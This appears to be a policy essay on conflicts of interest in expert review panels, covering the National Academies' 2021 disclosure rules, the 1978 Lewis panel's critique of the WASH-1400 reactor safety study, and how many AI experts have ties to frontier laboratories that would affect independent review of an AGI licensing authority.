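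One member the critics singled out was Farren Isaacs of Yale, who had founded a company that engineers microbes to make chemicals. He also had two relevant patents and research funding from DuPont. The spokesman, William Kearney, said Isaacs had no conflict that required disclosure because his company's technologies were not yet in use, and the term "conflict of interest" covered "only current interests, not prospective ones". That definition was a poor fit for the panel, because its job was to look 15 years ahead.

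The Academies' staff also choose committees, and the rules had covered them less thoroughly. Douglas Friedman, the staff member who recommended all 13 people for the panel, was then applying to run a non-profit that promotes synthetic biology. Three of the 13 sat on its board. He started the new job in July 2016. Friedman told Strom that this was a coincidence in a small community and that he had seen no reason to tell his employer about the job search. Kearney said Friedman should not have played the role he did.

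In April 2017, The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that the Academies had agreed to review their 2003 policy, apply the same reporting rules to staff as to committee members, and print the names of members with recognised conflicts in their reports. Until then the names had appeared only on the Academies' website. The Academies recognised a relevant conflict in 14 of the roughly 5,500 experts who served in 2016, or about one in 400. Krimsky and Schwab had found conflicts in six members of a single committee of 20. They had chosen a committee on a controversial subject, so the true rate across all committees was probably much lower, but a difference that large suggests that the Academies' definition missed many conflicts.

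### The policy since September 2021

The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* took effect on 7 September 2021, after a review that lasted more than four years. It applies to committees that write findings and recommendations, and it distinguishes interests that disqualify a person from ties that the person only has to disclose.

A person with a current financial interest that the committee's work could affect "directly and predictably" may not serve. Shares, patents and ownership of a business count, but diversified funds and assets worth less than $15,000 do not. The interests of a spouse, partner or dependent child count too. A current relationship with an organisation whose finances the work could affect in this way also disqualifies a person. Such relationships include a job, a seat on the board, paid consulting and service as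 an expert witness, and any payment counts, however small.

Research funding from such an organisation also disqualifies a scientist, unless the funder awarded it on merit and put no restrictions on how the scientist does the research or publishes the results.

Members must disclose past relationships of the same kinds from the last five years. They must also disclose current and past ties to any organisation that has taken a public position on an issue central to the committee's work. If they have published anything in those five years that takes such a position, they must disclose that too. The Academies publish these disclosures when they form the committee and again in its report.

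The Academies can still appoint someone with a disqualifying conflict if they decide that it is unavoidable, meaning that they could not find anyone else who had the required expertise, was available and had no conflict. They must disclose the conflict when they form the committee, post it on their website and include it in the report. An appendix to the National Academies' *Toward Equitable Innovation in Health and Medicine* (2023) contains several such disclosures, one of which mentions a senior post in AI for healthcare at IBM Research. The standard explanation there is that the Academies could not find an equally qualified person without a conflict, but it does not include any account of how hard they looked.

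The financial rules seem to have stayed the same since 2021. The National Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form*, revised on 28 January 2025, has the same $15,000 threshold, five-year period and exception for merit grants. It also asks members about speeches and social media posts. Two days later the Academies revised a separate policy for their oversight boards, the *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which uses the same threshold. A board member with a conflict has to stay out of the decision concerned but can remain on the board.

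Krimsky and Schwab got part of what they asked for. They wanted members to report three years of past ties, and the Academies chose five years. But they wanted to abolish the $10,000 threshold for investments, and the Academies raised it. The new policy deals with individuals, so it would not have required the crops report to mention the gifts from Monsanto, DuPont and Dow. POGO objected that the policy still fails to keep people with troubling interests off committees, since past ties do not disqualify anyone.

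Under the 2021 policy, the crops report would probably have disclosed more. Mallory-Smith's funding from Scotts was recent enough to require disclosure, unless it was an unrestricted merit grant. Current company grants would have disqualified other members unless the same exception applied or the Academies declared the conflicts unavoidable. The patents would have mattered only if they were worth at least $15,000 to the inventor and a general report on GE crops could affect their value directly and predictably, which the Academies could reasonably have doubted.

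Outsiders still cannot verify what members declare, because the form is confidential and the Academies keep their copy only until the committee finishes its work. This secrecy exposes the Academies to criticism of every kind, including from people who mainly dislike a report's conclusions. *Fossil Funded GOPers Claim National Academies Have Conflicts of Interest* (Gross, 2026) reported in April that Republicans had accused the Academies of conflicts of interest over their climate study. In July, three Republican chairmen demanded documents that the Academies had withheld as privileged or confidential, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *SST Leaders Press National Academies for Requested Documents in Ongoing Oversight Investigation*. The chairmen suggested that people evaluate the findings under investigation with care until the documents arrive.

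### Applying the policy to three AI experts

Suppose an AGI authority licenses frontier laboratories and asks the Academies to review how it decides on licences. The laboratories' income depends on those decisions, so the review could affect their finances directly and predictably. Academies staff are considering three people for the committee.

The first is an engineer who works at a laboratory and owns shares in it. The policy bars him because of his job, so selling his shares would not make him eligible. The shares would also bar him if they are worth $15,000 or more. He could serve only if the Academies declared his conflict unavoidable and published it, but he could then take a full part in the committee's work. The policy does not limit how many such members a committee can have, but it requires an appropriate range of perspectives.

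The policy does not bar a professor whose research depends on a large grant from the same laboratory, if the laboratory awarded it on merit and without restrictions. Nor does it require her to disclose the grant, because the exception for merit grants also applies to disclosure. The Academies may still choose to make the grant public under a general clause on information that might affect how people see the committee. If she also had a consulting contract with the laboratory for $500 a year, the policy would bar her.

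The exception is the weakest part of the policy. It makes sense for a government research agency that funds thousands of scientists after independent review, but less so for a company whose own staff may decide which proposals have merit and whether to renew the money. A professor who is free to publish what she likes may still hesitate to criticise the source of her next grant. Because the policy covers research support for the individual, it also would not cover a laboratory's gift to her department.

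The last candidate left a laboratory three years ago and holds no shares. He can serve, but the Academies must disclose his old job when they announce the committee and again in its report. In two more years they would no longer have to, unless something else about his past seemed likely to affect public confidence. The form has no question about whether he is applying to go back, even though Kearney said that a staff member negotiating for a job should not have helped choose a committee. The disclosure also would not show whether he left on good terms, and he might be loyal to his former colleagues or bitterly opposed to them.

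He also affects whether the engineer's conflict is avoidable. It is avoidable if the committee needs someone who has trained a frontier model, because he qualifies. He does not qualify if the committee needs someone who has trained one in the past year, and perhaps everyone who does still works for a laboratory. The Academies decide how to describe the required expertise, so in a fast-moving field they can largely decide which conflicts are unavoidable. Publishing whom they approached, and why slightly older experience would not do, would make that decision easier to check.

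Financial rules also miss the stake that people have in their own line of work. When the Academies named a provisional committee on the need for monkeys and other primates in research, the Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies’ Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* objected that 10 of its 13 members had used animals in their own research. Those members had a reason to think such research necessary even if they owned no shares. The Academies treat this as a question of balance, and their 2021 policy lets people with strong views serve if they are open to changing them. Balancing the AI committee would mean finding members who don't depend on the technology for their careers but know enough to argue with those who do.

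## The 1978 review of the US reactor safety study

In 1977 the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, appointed a panel of nuclear insiders and critics to review the government's estimate of how likely reactors were to have a serious accident. Few people could follow the calculations, and many of those who could worked for the nuclear industry or for laboratories that the government had built. Even so, the panel's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) found serious faults in the estimate. Four months later the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the part that most people had read.

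### The study and its summary

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the *Reactor Safety Study* in the summer of 1972. It wanted a basis for advising Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry must pay after a nuclear accident. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study as a consultant, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day. Sixty people worked on it, mostly at AEC headquarters, and it cost about $4 million. Before they finished, Congress abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the final version in October 1975. Nuclear engineers usually call the study WASH-1400, after its report number.

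The executive summary compared reactors with everyday dangers. With 100 plants running, the average American would have a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident, compared with one in 4,000 for car accidents and one in two million for lightning. Fires, explosions and other accidents were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people. One graph plotted nuclear plants alongside earthquakes and meteors. The study team added that it was not judging whether the risk was acceptable.

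These comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out cancers that might appear decades later. The reason given in a footnote was that nobody had figures for the long-term effects of the other accidents. According to the notes under the graphs, the true probabilities might be up to five times higher or lower than the estimates. The NRC repeated the comparisons in a press release, in which its chairman called the study "a soundly based and impressive work".

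### Event trees and fault trees

The most important accident was a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts. No reactor of the type under study had melted its fuel in about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation, so Rasmussen's team had to estimate the probability of a melt from the probabilities of smaller failures. The team used event trees, which start with one mishap, such as a broken pipe, and trace its possible consequences, branching wherever a safety system might work or fail. It also used fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

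Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can keep the fuel cool. If each pump fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 100, so the fuel melts once in 100,000 years. But the pumps may share a power cable. If a fault in the cable stops both of them one time in 20, the fuel melts at least five times as often.

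Common cause failures, in which one event disables several systems at once, were the hardest part of the study's calculation. They were also a practical problem. In July 1975 the NRC cited the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which had recently had a serious fire, for failing to separate its duplicate safety systems properly.

### Early criticism and pressure from Congress

The AEC had circulated a draft in 1974 and received more than 1,800 pages of comments from the EPA, the nuclear industry, the Union of Concerned Scientists (an advocacy group) and others. The American Physical Society, the professional body of US physicists, also commented. In 1975 it had its own study group on the safety of water-cooled reactors, led by Harold Lewis of the University of California, Santa Barbara.

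Several reviewers asked the study team to label the graphs in the summary "early fatalities" instead of "fatalities", but the team kept the old label. A reviewer from one company, which had listed 45 deficiencies in the draft, later told Lewis's panel that most of them were still in the final version.

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for the NRC's energy and environment work, held hearings on the study in June 1976. In March 1977 he asked the NRC to appoint a group that included critics to write a new summary. The commissioners refused, arguing that a new summary would not change what the original team had thought. Instead, they offered an independent review of the criticisms and of newer methods. Udall gave up on the new summary that June but insisted that the group establish what the study did and did not show about reactor safety. The group's charter required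 it to clarify the study's "achievements and limitations", which met this demand. The NRC, like the EPA with its formaldehyde assessment three decades later, invited reviewers because a member of Congress wanted them.

### Who sat on the panel

Levine, who had been the study's staff director at the AEC, was by then the NRC's director of research. With the commissioners' approval, he asked Lewis to be chairman, and the two redrafted the charter and drew up a list of members. The commissioners approved both on 30 June 1977. Levine therefore helped choose the people who would judge his own study, although Udall's demand for critics limited his choice.

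| Member | Post when appointed | Relevant ties |
|---|---|---|
| Harold Lewis (chairman) | Physics professor, University of California, Santa Barbara | Chaired the Physical Society's study |
| Robert Budnitz | Head of energy and environment research, Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory | Served on the Physical Society's study; joined the NRC in August 1978 |
| Herbert Kouts | Head of nuclear energy, Brookhaven National Laboratory | Directed reactor safety research at the AEC, then all research at the NRC, between 1973 and 1976 |
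| Walter Loewenstein | Head of nuclear safety and analysis, Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) | His employer, the electricity companies' research body, had commented on the study |
| William Rowe | Head of radiation programmes, EPA | His agency had commented on the study |
| Frank von Hippel | Research scientist, Princeton University | Served on the Physical Society's study; a well-known critic of WASH-1400 |
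| Fredrik Zachariasen | Physics professor, California Institute of Technology | None listed |

According to Lewis and colleagues, the group included past critics of the study, past defenders and people who had not been involved. They did not name the defenders, but Kouts and Loewenstein were the members closest to the nuclear establishment. Before the panel met, Lewis wrote to Udall that he believed the existing summary was defective, so he was not neutral on everything. He did not promise anyone, including the NRC and the industry, that the outcome would support their views.

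In the spring of 1978 Budnitz accepted a job as Levine's deputy. Lewis wrote to the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, that some people would think this had damaged Budnitz's credibility, but that he wanted to keep him. He argued that learned and diligent people were in short supply and that the panel only had to be balanced as a whole. He added that other members, on both sides, had biases more open to criticism. He had not looked into whether any of them received NRC research money, but wrote that he would not be surprised if several did and that there was "no end to such things."

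Budnitz was supposed to start after the panel finished. The panel ran late, so he worked for Levine during the last month of the review. He later became director of the research office himself, according to the NRC.

Lewis argued that experts are scarce and some ties are unavoidable, much as the National Academies did in defending their panel on genetically engineered crops. He was much more open than the Academies about those ties. His panel's report printed the members' posts, the letters between Udall and the NRC, and Lewis's letter about Budnitz, so readers could decide for themselves how much the ties mattered. However, the report left the question of NRC funding unclear, which Lewis could have settled by asking six people.

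### What the panel found

The panel met 12 times between August 1977 and September 1978, and heard from NRC staff, the industry and critics of both. It concluded that event trees and fault trees were sound methods that the NRC should use more widely, and that WASH-1400 was a substantial advance on earlier attempts to estimate the risk. In a footnote, von Hippel doubted that anyone could use these methods to show with high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than the limit set by experience.

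The panel was much more critical of the numbers. It could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, but it was certain that the study team had greatly understated their uncertainty. It judged the team's factor of five too small but did not have time to work out a better one.

The review's most striking example concerned boiling water reactors, which shut down in an emergency by driving control rods into the core. The study team wanted to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts, so if the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts. The team also assumed, pessimistically, that whenever one rod failed there was a one in 100 chance that all three would, which gave one in a million. It then multiplied the two results and took the square root, which gave one in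 a billion.

An ordinary average of the same two results is about one in two million, or 500 times higher. There was no good reason to use either average, because the lower figure was calculated as if common causes did not exist. The panel wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind" and that NRC staff should have stopped defending it long ago. The practical error may have been smaller than this suggests. NRC staff had since used an actual fault at a German reactor to estimate the chance of a failed emergency shutdown, and their estimate was only four to five times higher than the one in WASH-1400.

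The team also made the mistake of applying detailed results from two reactors to 100 without estimating how much uncertainty this added. The panel was not convinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little to the risk as the team had concluded. In answer to a comment about groundwater, the team had written that after one type of accident, radioactive strontium in a fairly small river would stay well below the legal limit. Using the study's own numbers, the panel calculated a level ten times the limit. Some of the team's other choices probably exaggerated the danger. For example, the team gave little credit to operators' ability to improvise during an accident, as operators had done at Browns Ferry.

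The panel called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". It considered the summary a soothing statement to the public that did not belong in the study. The summary did not convey the full consequences of an accident or how uncertain the probabilities were.

The panel thought the study team was partly to blame for the obstacles earlier reviewers had faced. The report was nearly a foot thick and very hard to follow, and the time for comments was short. Staff had often been defensive and had evaded some good criticisms. The panel also noted that a very large share of the people able to review the study worked in the reactor industry, "where there were surely some inhibitions". Few organisations outside the industry had the resources for an adequate review. The NRC could write clearer reports, but engineers in the industry would be no freer to criticise them.

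The panel was gentler on the study team's motives. The Union of Concerned Scientists had drawn attention to memos by a team member, E. Gilbert, about how to deal with quality control at reactors. He described one approach in which the team would look only for evidence that quality control was adequate, but recommended a more honest one. The final study nevertheless left out a long section on the subject, which the team said was not relevant to its task. Gilbert gave the panel another reason. He wrote that the facts were indisputable, but that opponents of nuclear power could have misused them, so Rasmussen and Levine had been right to leave them out.

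Daniel Ford, who ran the Union, accused the team of deliberate dishonesty. The panel rejected the charge but strongly disapproved of the team even considering the first approach. Von Hippel dissociated himself from this part of the report. The panel's verdict seems generous, since Gilbert was defending the omission of accurate information on the grounds that it might help critics.

### From the panel's report to Three Mile Island

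The commissioners accepted the panel's findings in a policy statement on 18 January 1979. They withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. They went slightly further than the panel by saying they did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. They told staff to send the panel's report to everyone known to have received the study, and to distribute the study or its summary in future only with the critique attached. Staff also had to find out how far earlier licensing decisions had relied on the figures.

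Despite the headline of Science News' *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979), the commissioners had not disowned the whole study, and the NRC insisted on this in a reply to one correspondent. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast that month, Lewis said that the panel had no reason to believe Rasmussen's group had overstated or understated the risk, only the uncertainty, and that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

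The accident at Three Mile Island, after which US operators founded INPO, happened ten weeks after the policy statement. By then NRC staff could no longer use the study's probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision, but detailed procedures for using risk estimates were not due until 30 June. The commissioners' instructions did not require any immediate change at a working reactor.

Part of the panel's advice was about the kind of accident that later occurred at Three Mile Island. Rasmussen's team had found that minor disturbances, small leaks of cooling water and human errors contributed a good deal to the risk, and the panel complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. At Three Mile Island, a disturbance in the water supply led to a leak through a valve that stuck open, and operators who misunderstood the problem cut back the emergency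 cooling. The accident came six months after the panel's report, which was probably too soon for the NRC to have acted on it, but the NRC had had the original finding for more than three years. The panel blamed the study's executive summary for diverting attention from more serious safety issues. Critics and defenders had argued over whether reactors were as safe as the summary claimed, and the most useful part of the study got less attention.

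The advice on peer review took longer to show results. In June 1989 the NRC's research office formed a committee of US and foreign experts under the federal advisory committee law to review the successor to WASH-1400.

### Why the panel was candid

Reviewers had made several of the same criticisms years earlier and the study team had evaded them, so good arguments were not enough. Without pressure from Udall, there would probably have been no panel. The commissioners sent their policy statement to him and to the heads of two other congressional subcommittees on the day they issued it. But his pressure does not explain what the panel wrote, since its members could have told him that the summary was fair.

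The narrowness of the question probably helped more. Lewis and his colleagues had to decide whether a calculation was right, not whether the United States should have nuclear power, on which they might never have agreed. The panel observed that the control rod method had caused more uproar than any other part of the probability work because it was well defined mathematically. On vaguer subjects each side simply told the other it was wrong, but an industry researcher and a critic could both see that the method's square root made no sense.

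The question was also fairly safe for the NRC, the panel's sponsor. The panel embarrassed the NRC over a study that the AEC had begun, but it endorsed the study's method and recommended using it more, which meant more work for people in the field. It did not call for any reactor to close. The same seven people might have been less united or less frank if Udall had asked whether the NRC was too close to the industry, as Japan's parliamentary inquiry later asked about NISA. The case is good evidence that experts can find technical errors in their sponsor's work, but much weaker evidence that they can expose regulatory capture.

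Publication must have had some effect, because the commissioners could not shelve a report that Udall and the study's critics could read. But it cannot have been enough by itself, since the IAEA's 2007 report on NISA was also public and was much milder. Lewis credited the commissioners, who he said had encouraged the panel to "call the shots as we saw them" and had never tried to influence it.

The panel's mixed membership mattered mainly because it made the report harder to dismiss. NRC staff could treat a complaint from the Union of Concerned Scientists as an attack on nuclear power, but they could hardly do the same with findings also signed by Kouts, the NRC's own former head of research, and Loewenstein, from the electricity companies' institute, EPRI. Critics had less reason to suspect a whitewash with von Hippel on the panel. People in the industry also read the findings, and EPRI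 later compared the panel's review with its own earlier work on the study.

To remedy shared ties, a mixed panel must meet two requirements, which the NRC met only in part. The panel needs critics who understand the work and do not depend on the industry for their living. The NRC found von Hippel, but he was the only member whom Lewis singled out as a public critic. The panel also needs room for disagreement, because otherwise seven people with different loyalties may agree on whatever offends none of them. Von Hippel could not change the panel's verdict on the missing quality control section, but readers could see from his footnote that the panel was not unanimous.

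## How closely AI experts are tied to the frontier laboratories

A panel that reviews an AGI authority would need independent critics, as the 1978 reactor panel did. It could not find them if nearly every competent expert had ties to a frontier laboratory, a company that develops the most capable general AI models. The available figures do not suggest that nearly all AI researchers have such ties, but that is probably close to true of the much smaller group who know from experience how to train a frontier model.

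### What counts as a tie

Jobs, shares and research grants are the obvious ties to a laboratory, and the National Academies' policy has rules on all three. Free computing time or early access to a model can matter more to an academic than money, because she may have no other way to run her experiments.

Leaving a laboratory does not end every tie. A former employee may still hold shares, and her contract may forbid her to disclose what she learned there. A confidentiality clause is an awkward problem for a panel, since it can silence a reviewer who has nothing to gain from the laboratory and would like to criticise it. (Outside evaluators' contracts can raise the same problem.)

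Other ties are harder to see. A doctoral student who has never dealt with a laboratory may avoid offending one because he hopes to work there. A non-profit may refuse laboratory money but depend on a donor who owns laboratory shares, and its staff might not know.

Researchers can count only some of the ties between AI experts and the frontier laboratories. Recent counts of AI papers rely on the employers and grants listed in each paper. They leave out shareholdings, confidentiality terms, hopes of future jobs and donors' investments.

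### Doctorates, models and computing power

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has the broadest set of figures. The index is itself tied to industry, since a committee of academic and industry experts steers it, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

The index takes its figures on new doctorates from the Taulbee Survey of university departments in the United States and Canada. In 2024, 63 percent of new AI PhDs there went into industry, 32 percent into academia and 2 percent into government. The rest were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. Excluding this group, industry's share was 65 percent, down from a peak of 77 percent in 2022. The number joining companies barely changed over those two years, from 280 to 288, while the number staying in academia rose from 79 to 145.

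"Industry" in this survey means any company, so a graduate who joins a bank or a carmaker counts the same as one who joins OpenAI. The share going to frontier laboratories must be smaller than 63 percent, but the survey does not show by how much.

Companies dominate the building of models far more than the hiring of graduates. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models from 2025, using a list kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. Companies built 87, universities built one, and companies and universities built five together. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba alone account for 42 of the 95. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so the list is not a census, but companies would still dominate unless the list were very different.

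The figures on computing power are less direct. The world's AI chips had a combined capacity equal to about 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. Nvidia supplied over 60 percent of that capacity, but this share doesn't show who owns the chips. Stanford HAI attributes the growth in capacity to demand for frontier training and to hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Companies also account for the largest training runs on Epoch AI's list, so an academic who wanted to repeat one would probably need a company's help or substantial government support.

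### Papers with a company's name or money on them

Published research is much less concentrated. According to Stanford HAI, universities produced 68 percent of the 2024 AI publications with known author affiliations, government institutions 12 percent and companies 11 percent. But an academic paper can have a co-author who works for a company, or have company funding.

Three studies looked for these ties in different sets of papers. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) examined preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) looked for company funding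 in the acknowledgements of conference papers.

| Study | Sample | What it counts | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maganur and Kejriwal | 44,832 preprints from 2025 in the AI category of the arXiv server | At least one author at a company | About 35 percent of those with known affiliations |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 NLP papers, 2000 to 2024 | At least one author at a company | 28 percent overall, more than a third in 2024 |
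| Gnewuch and Ruas | 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences, 1998 to 2022 | Company funding that the authors acknowledge | 10 percent for 2018 to 2022 |

Maganur and Kejriwal used a language model to sort the affiliations. Its results matched a human check on 93 of 100 papers, but it could not classify more than a third of the preprints from 2025. The researchers inspected 50 of the unclassified preprints by hand and found that 38 percent had a company author. If that small sample is typical, about 36 percent of all the preprints have a company author, so the missing classifications probably matter little.

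Bosten and Kleinberg matched affiliations against lists of company and university names. They call every company affiliation a conflict of interest, whether or not the author acts on it. Fewer than 3 percent of the papers came entirely from companies, so most of the papers they count as conflicted were written jointly with academics. They also note that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main NLP conferences, does not require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

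The 10 percent in the funding study is a lower bound because the study misses unacknowledged grants. Public or non-profit money supported 51 percent of the papers.

Company involvement in published research also seems to have peaked. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five conferences from 2014 to 2024 and finds that the share of papers with industry authors has fallen since 2018–2021. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that the share of conference papers written jointly by industry and academia rose until 2020 or 2021 and then declined. In an earlier study, summarised in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues (2023) examined 115,234 papers and warned that industry was increasingly dominating AI research, a warning that still holds for AI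 models.

Industry's share of papers may be falling because companies are publishing less of what they know, rather than because academics have become more independent. According to Stanford HAI, industry contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only six in 2024, while its share of notable models kept growing. If companies now keep more of their best work private, outside reviewers have less to learn from.

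Counting papers also exaggerates the share of people with ties, because one company employee among ten authors is enough for a paper to count. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found that 49 percent of papers in that field had an author with recent ties to a technology company, but only 21 percent of authors did. The AI studies did not make the same comparison. Still, if about a third of AI papers have a company author, most AI researchers probably do not work for a company, and many thousands of them could read a safety report and ask sensible questions about it.

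### Who could judge a frontier training run?

Many of those thousands could not judge a training run, in which a developer adjusts a model's internal values by having it learn from enormous amounts of data. A run can take more than 100 days for the leading models. A reviewer might have to decide whether a sudden jump in a test score reflects a new ability, test questions that leaked into the training data, or a fault in the code. People learn to tell the difference mainly by training large models, and nearly all the recent ones belong to companies.

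None of the studies above separates this group from other AI researchers, so their figures do not show how many of its members have ties. The proportion must be far higher than a third, because anyone who has trained a model at a frontier laboratory has at least the tie of having worked there.

There are a few places to find experts outside the companies. One is the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit that is also on Epoch AI's list. Its OLMo 3.1 Think 32B model has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) than Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, but performs comparably on several tests. The people who built it know a great deal about how training goes wrong, although some faults may appear only in much larger models.

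For those, a panel would have to turn to former laboratory staff, or to current staff under something like the National Academies' rule on unavoidable conflicts. Former staff are the better choice if they have sold their shares and are free to talk. Their knowledge goes out of date quickly, though, and a laboratory could dismiss their criticism by saying it no longer works that way.

### Experts who stand further off

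Government institutes that test AI models pay their staff from public funds, which removes the most obvious financial tie to the laboratories. But the staff may still need a laboratory's cooperation to see its models, and some may hope to work there later. The institutes also have trouble recruiting. Only nine of the new PhDs in the 2024 survey went to government, though that was up from a very low level a few years earlier.

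Academics without company money are a much larger group, but they have less access to information about the models. Developers withheld the training code of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data for several of their largest models. An independent professor may therefore understand the published science very well but know little about the particular model she is reviewing. A panel can partly solve this by giving her the documents, which is easier than freeing an engineer from his employer's influence.

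Some of the work does not require an AI researcher. A security specialist who tests banks' computer systems could check how easily a thief might copy a model. An auditor could check whether a laboratory followed its own procedures. A safety engineer from aviation could ask whether one fault would disable several safeguards at once. Wahlström and his colleagues suggested outsiders like these for WANO's teams.

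These specialists usually earn most of their income outside the laboratories, but their firms may have, or want, laboratories as clients. They could not judge whether a laboratory had chosen the right test for a dangerous ability. A panel would need both these specialists and AI experts.

### Do ties change judgments?

The best evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

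Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked well, with a 95 percent confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) of 1.17 to 1.37. If 50 of every 100 other studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 company-funded ones would. Company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The ratio for side effects was 1.37, but with an interval of 0.64 to 2.93 there was no clear difference. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

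Examining the studies' methods more closely would not necessarily have exposed the bias. Company-funded studies did no worse than the others on most items of the standard checklist, and they more often had satisfactory blinding, meaning that participants or researchers did not know who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there was an industry bias that the checklist could not explain. Conclusions also matched results less often in company-funded studies, at 0.83 times the rate in the others (0.70 to 0.98).

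Newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding, compared with 85 of 106 with mixed funding. Bias may not explain all of this difference, because companies may test products they already have good reason to believe in.

The effect of industry funding does not always run in the same direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies without company money reported larger benefits from these cholesterol drugs than company-funded studies did. But 18 of the 19 company-funded studies drew conclusions in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of the 28 others. That difference is just small enough to be due to chance, but it is consistent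 with Cochrane's finding that the conclusions of sponsored studies often do not match their results.

A panel that reviews an AGI authority would mostly weigh evidence that others produced, so studies of literature reviews are a closer comparison than studies of trials. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* looked at reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect people's weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsorship. Four reviews are far too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably. They were also written by sponsored teams, whereas a panel can mix people with and without ties, as the 1978 reactor panel did.

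For AI itself, the direct evidence concerns which questions researchers ask. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a finding by Strauss and colleagues (2025) that company research concentrates on work done before a model's release, such as testing and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Problems that arise in use, such as biased outputs, get less attention. Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers increasingly cite other company-funded papers. These findings suggest that a panel of experts with company ties might test a model thoroughly before release but overlook problems that arise afterwards, though neither finding shows that such an expert would judge a particular model too kindly.

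Social media research shows that people who judge others' work can have ties to the industry concerned. Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft within the three to five years for which the journals require disclosure. They counted employment, funding and joint work with company staff as ties. Fewer than half of the papers with ties disclosed them. Of the 80 academic editors they could identify, 34 percent had ties, as did 30 percent of 82 named reviewers. Most reviewers are anonymous, so those who allowed the journals to name them may not be typical.

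Ties were also more common among prominent researchers, and those with six or more papers in the sample almost always had them. If AI is similar, an authority that picks the best-known researchers will get a panel with more conflicts of interest than the field's average would suggest. An older study that Gnewuch and Ruas cite gives some reason to expect this. It found that 59 percent of papers in top journals on the ethical and social effects of AI had an author with financial ties to large technology companies.

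Public records probably miss much of the funding that researchers receive from companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared editors' CVs with public sources and found only 14 percent of the years of company funding in both. Counts of acknowledged funding in AI may be too low for the same reason. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports several cases in which researchers named their company funding and then declared that they had no competing interests. It suggests that they regard such ties as irrelevant to their choices. This belief is a more likely problem for an AI panel than corruption, and harder to fix, because a reviewer who believes that a grant has no effect on her will not guard against its influence.

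### "Pacing the Frontier"

The people most closely tied to the laboratories sometimes speak against their industry's apparent interests. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the aim as being able to slow development if that becomes necessary.

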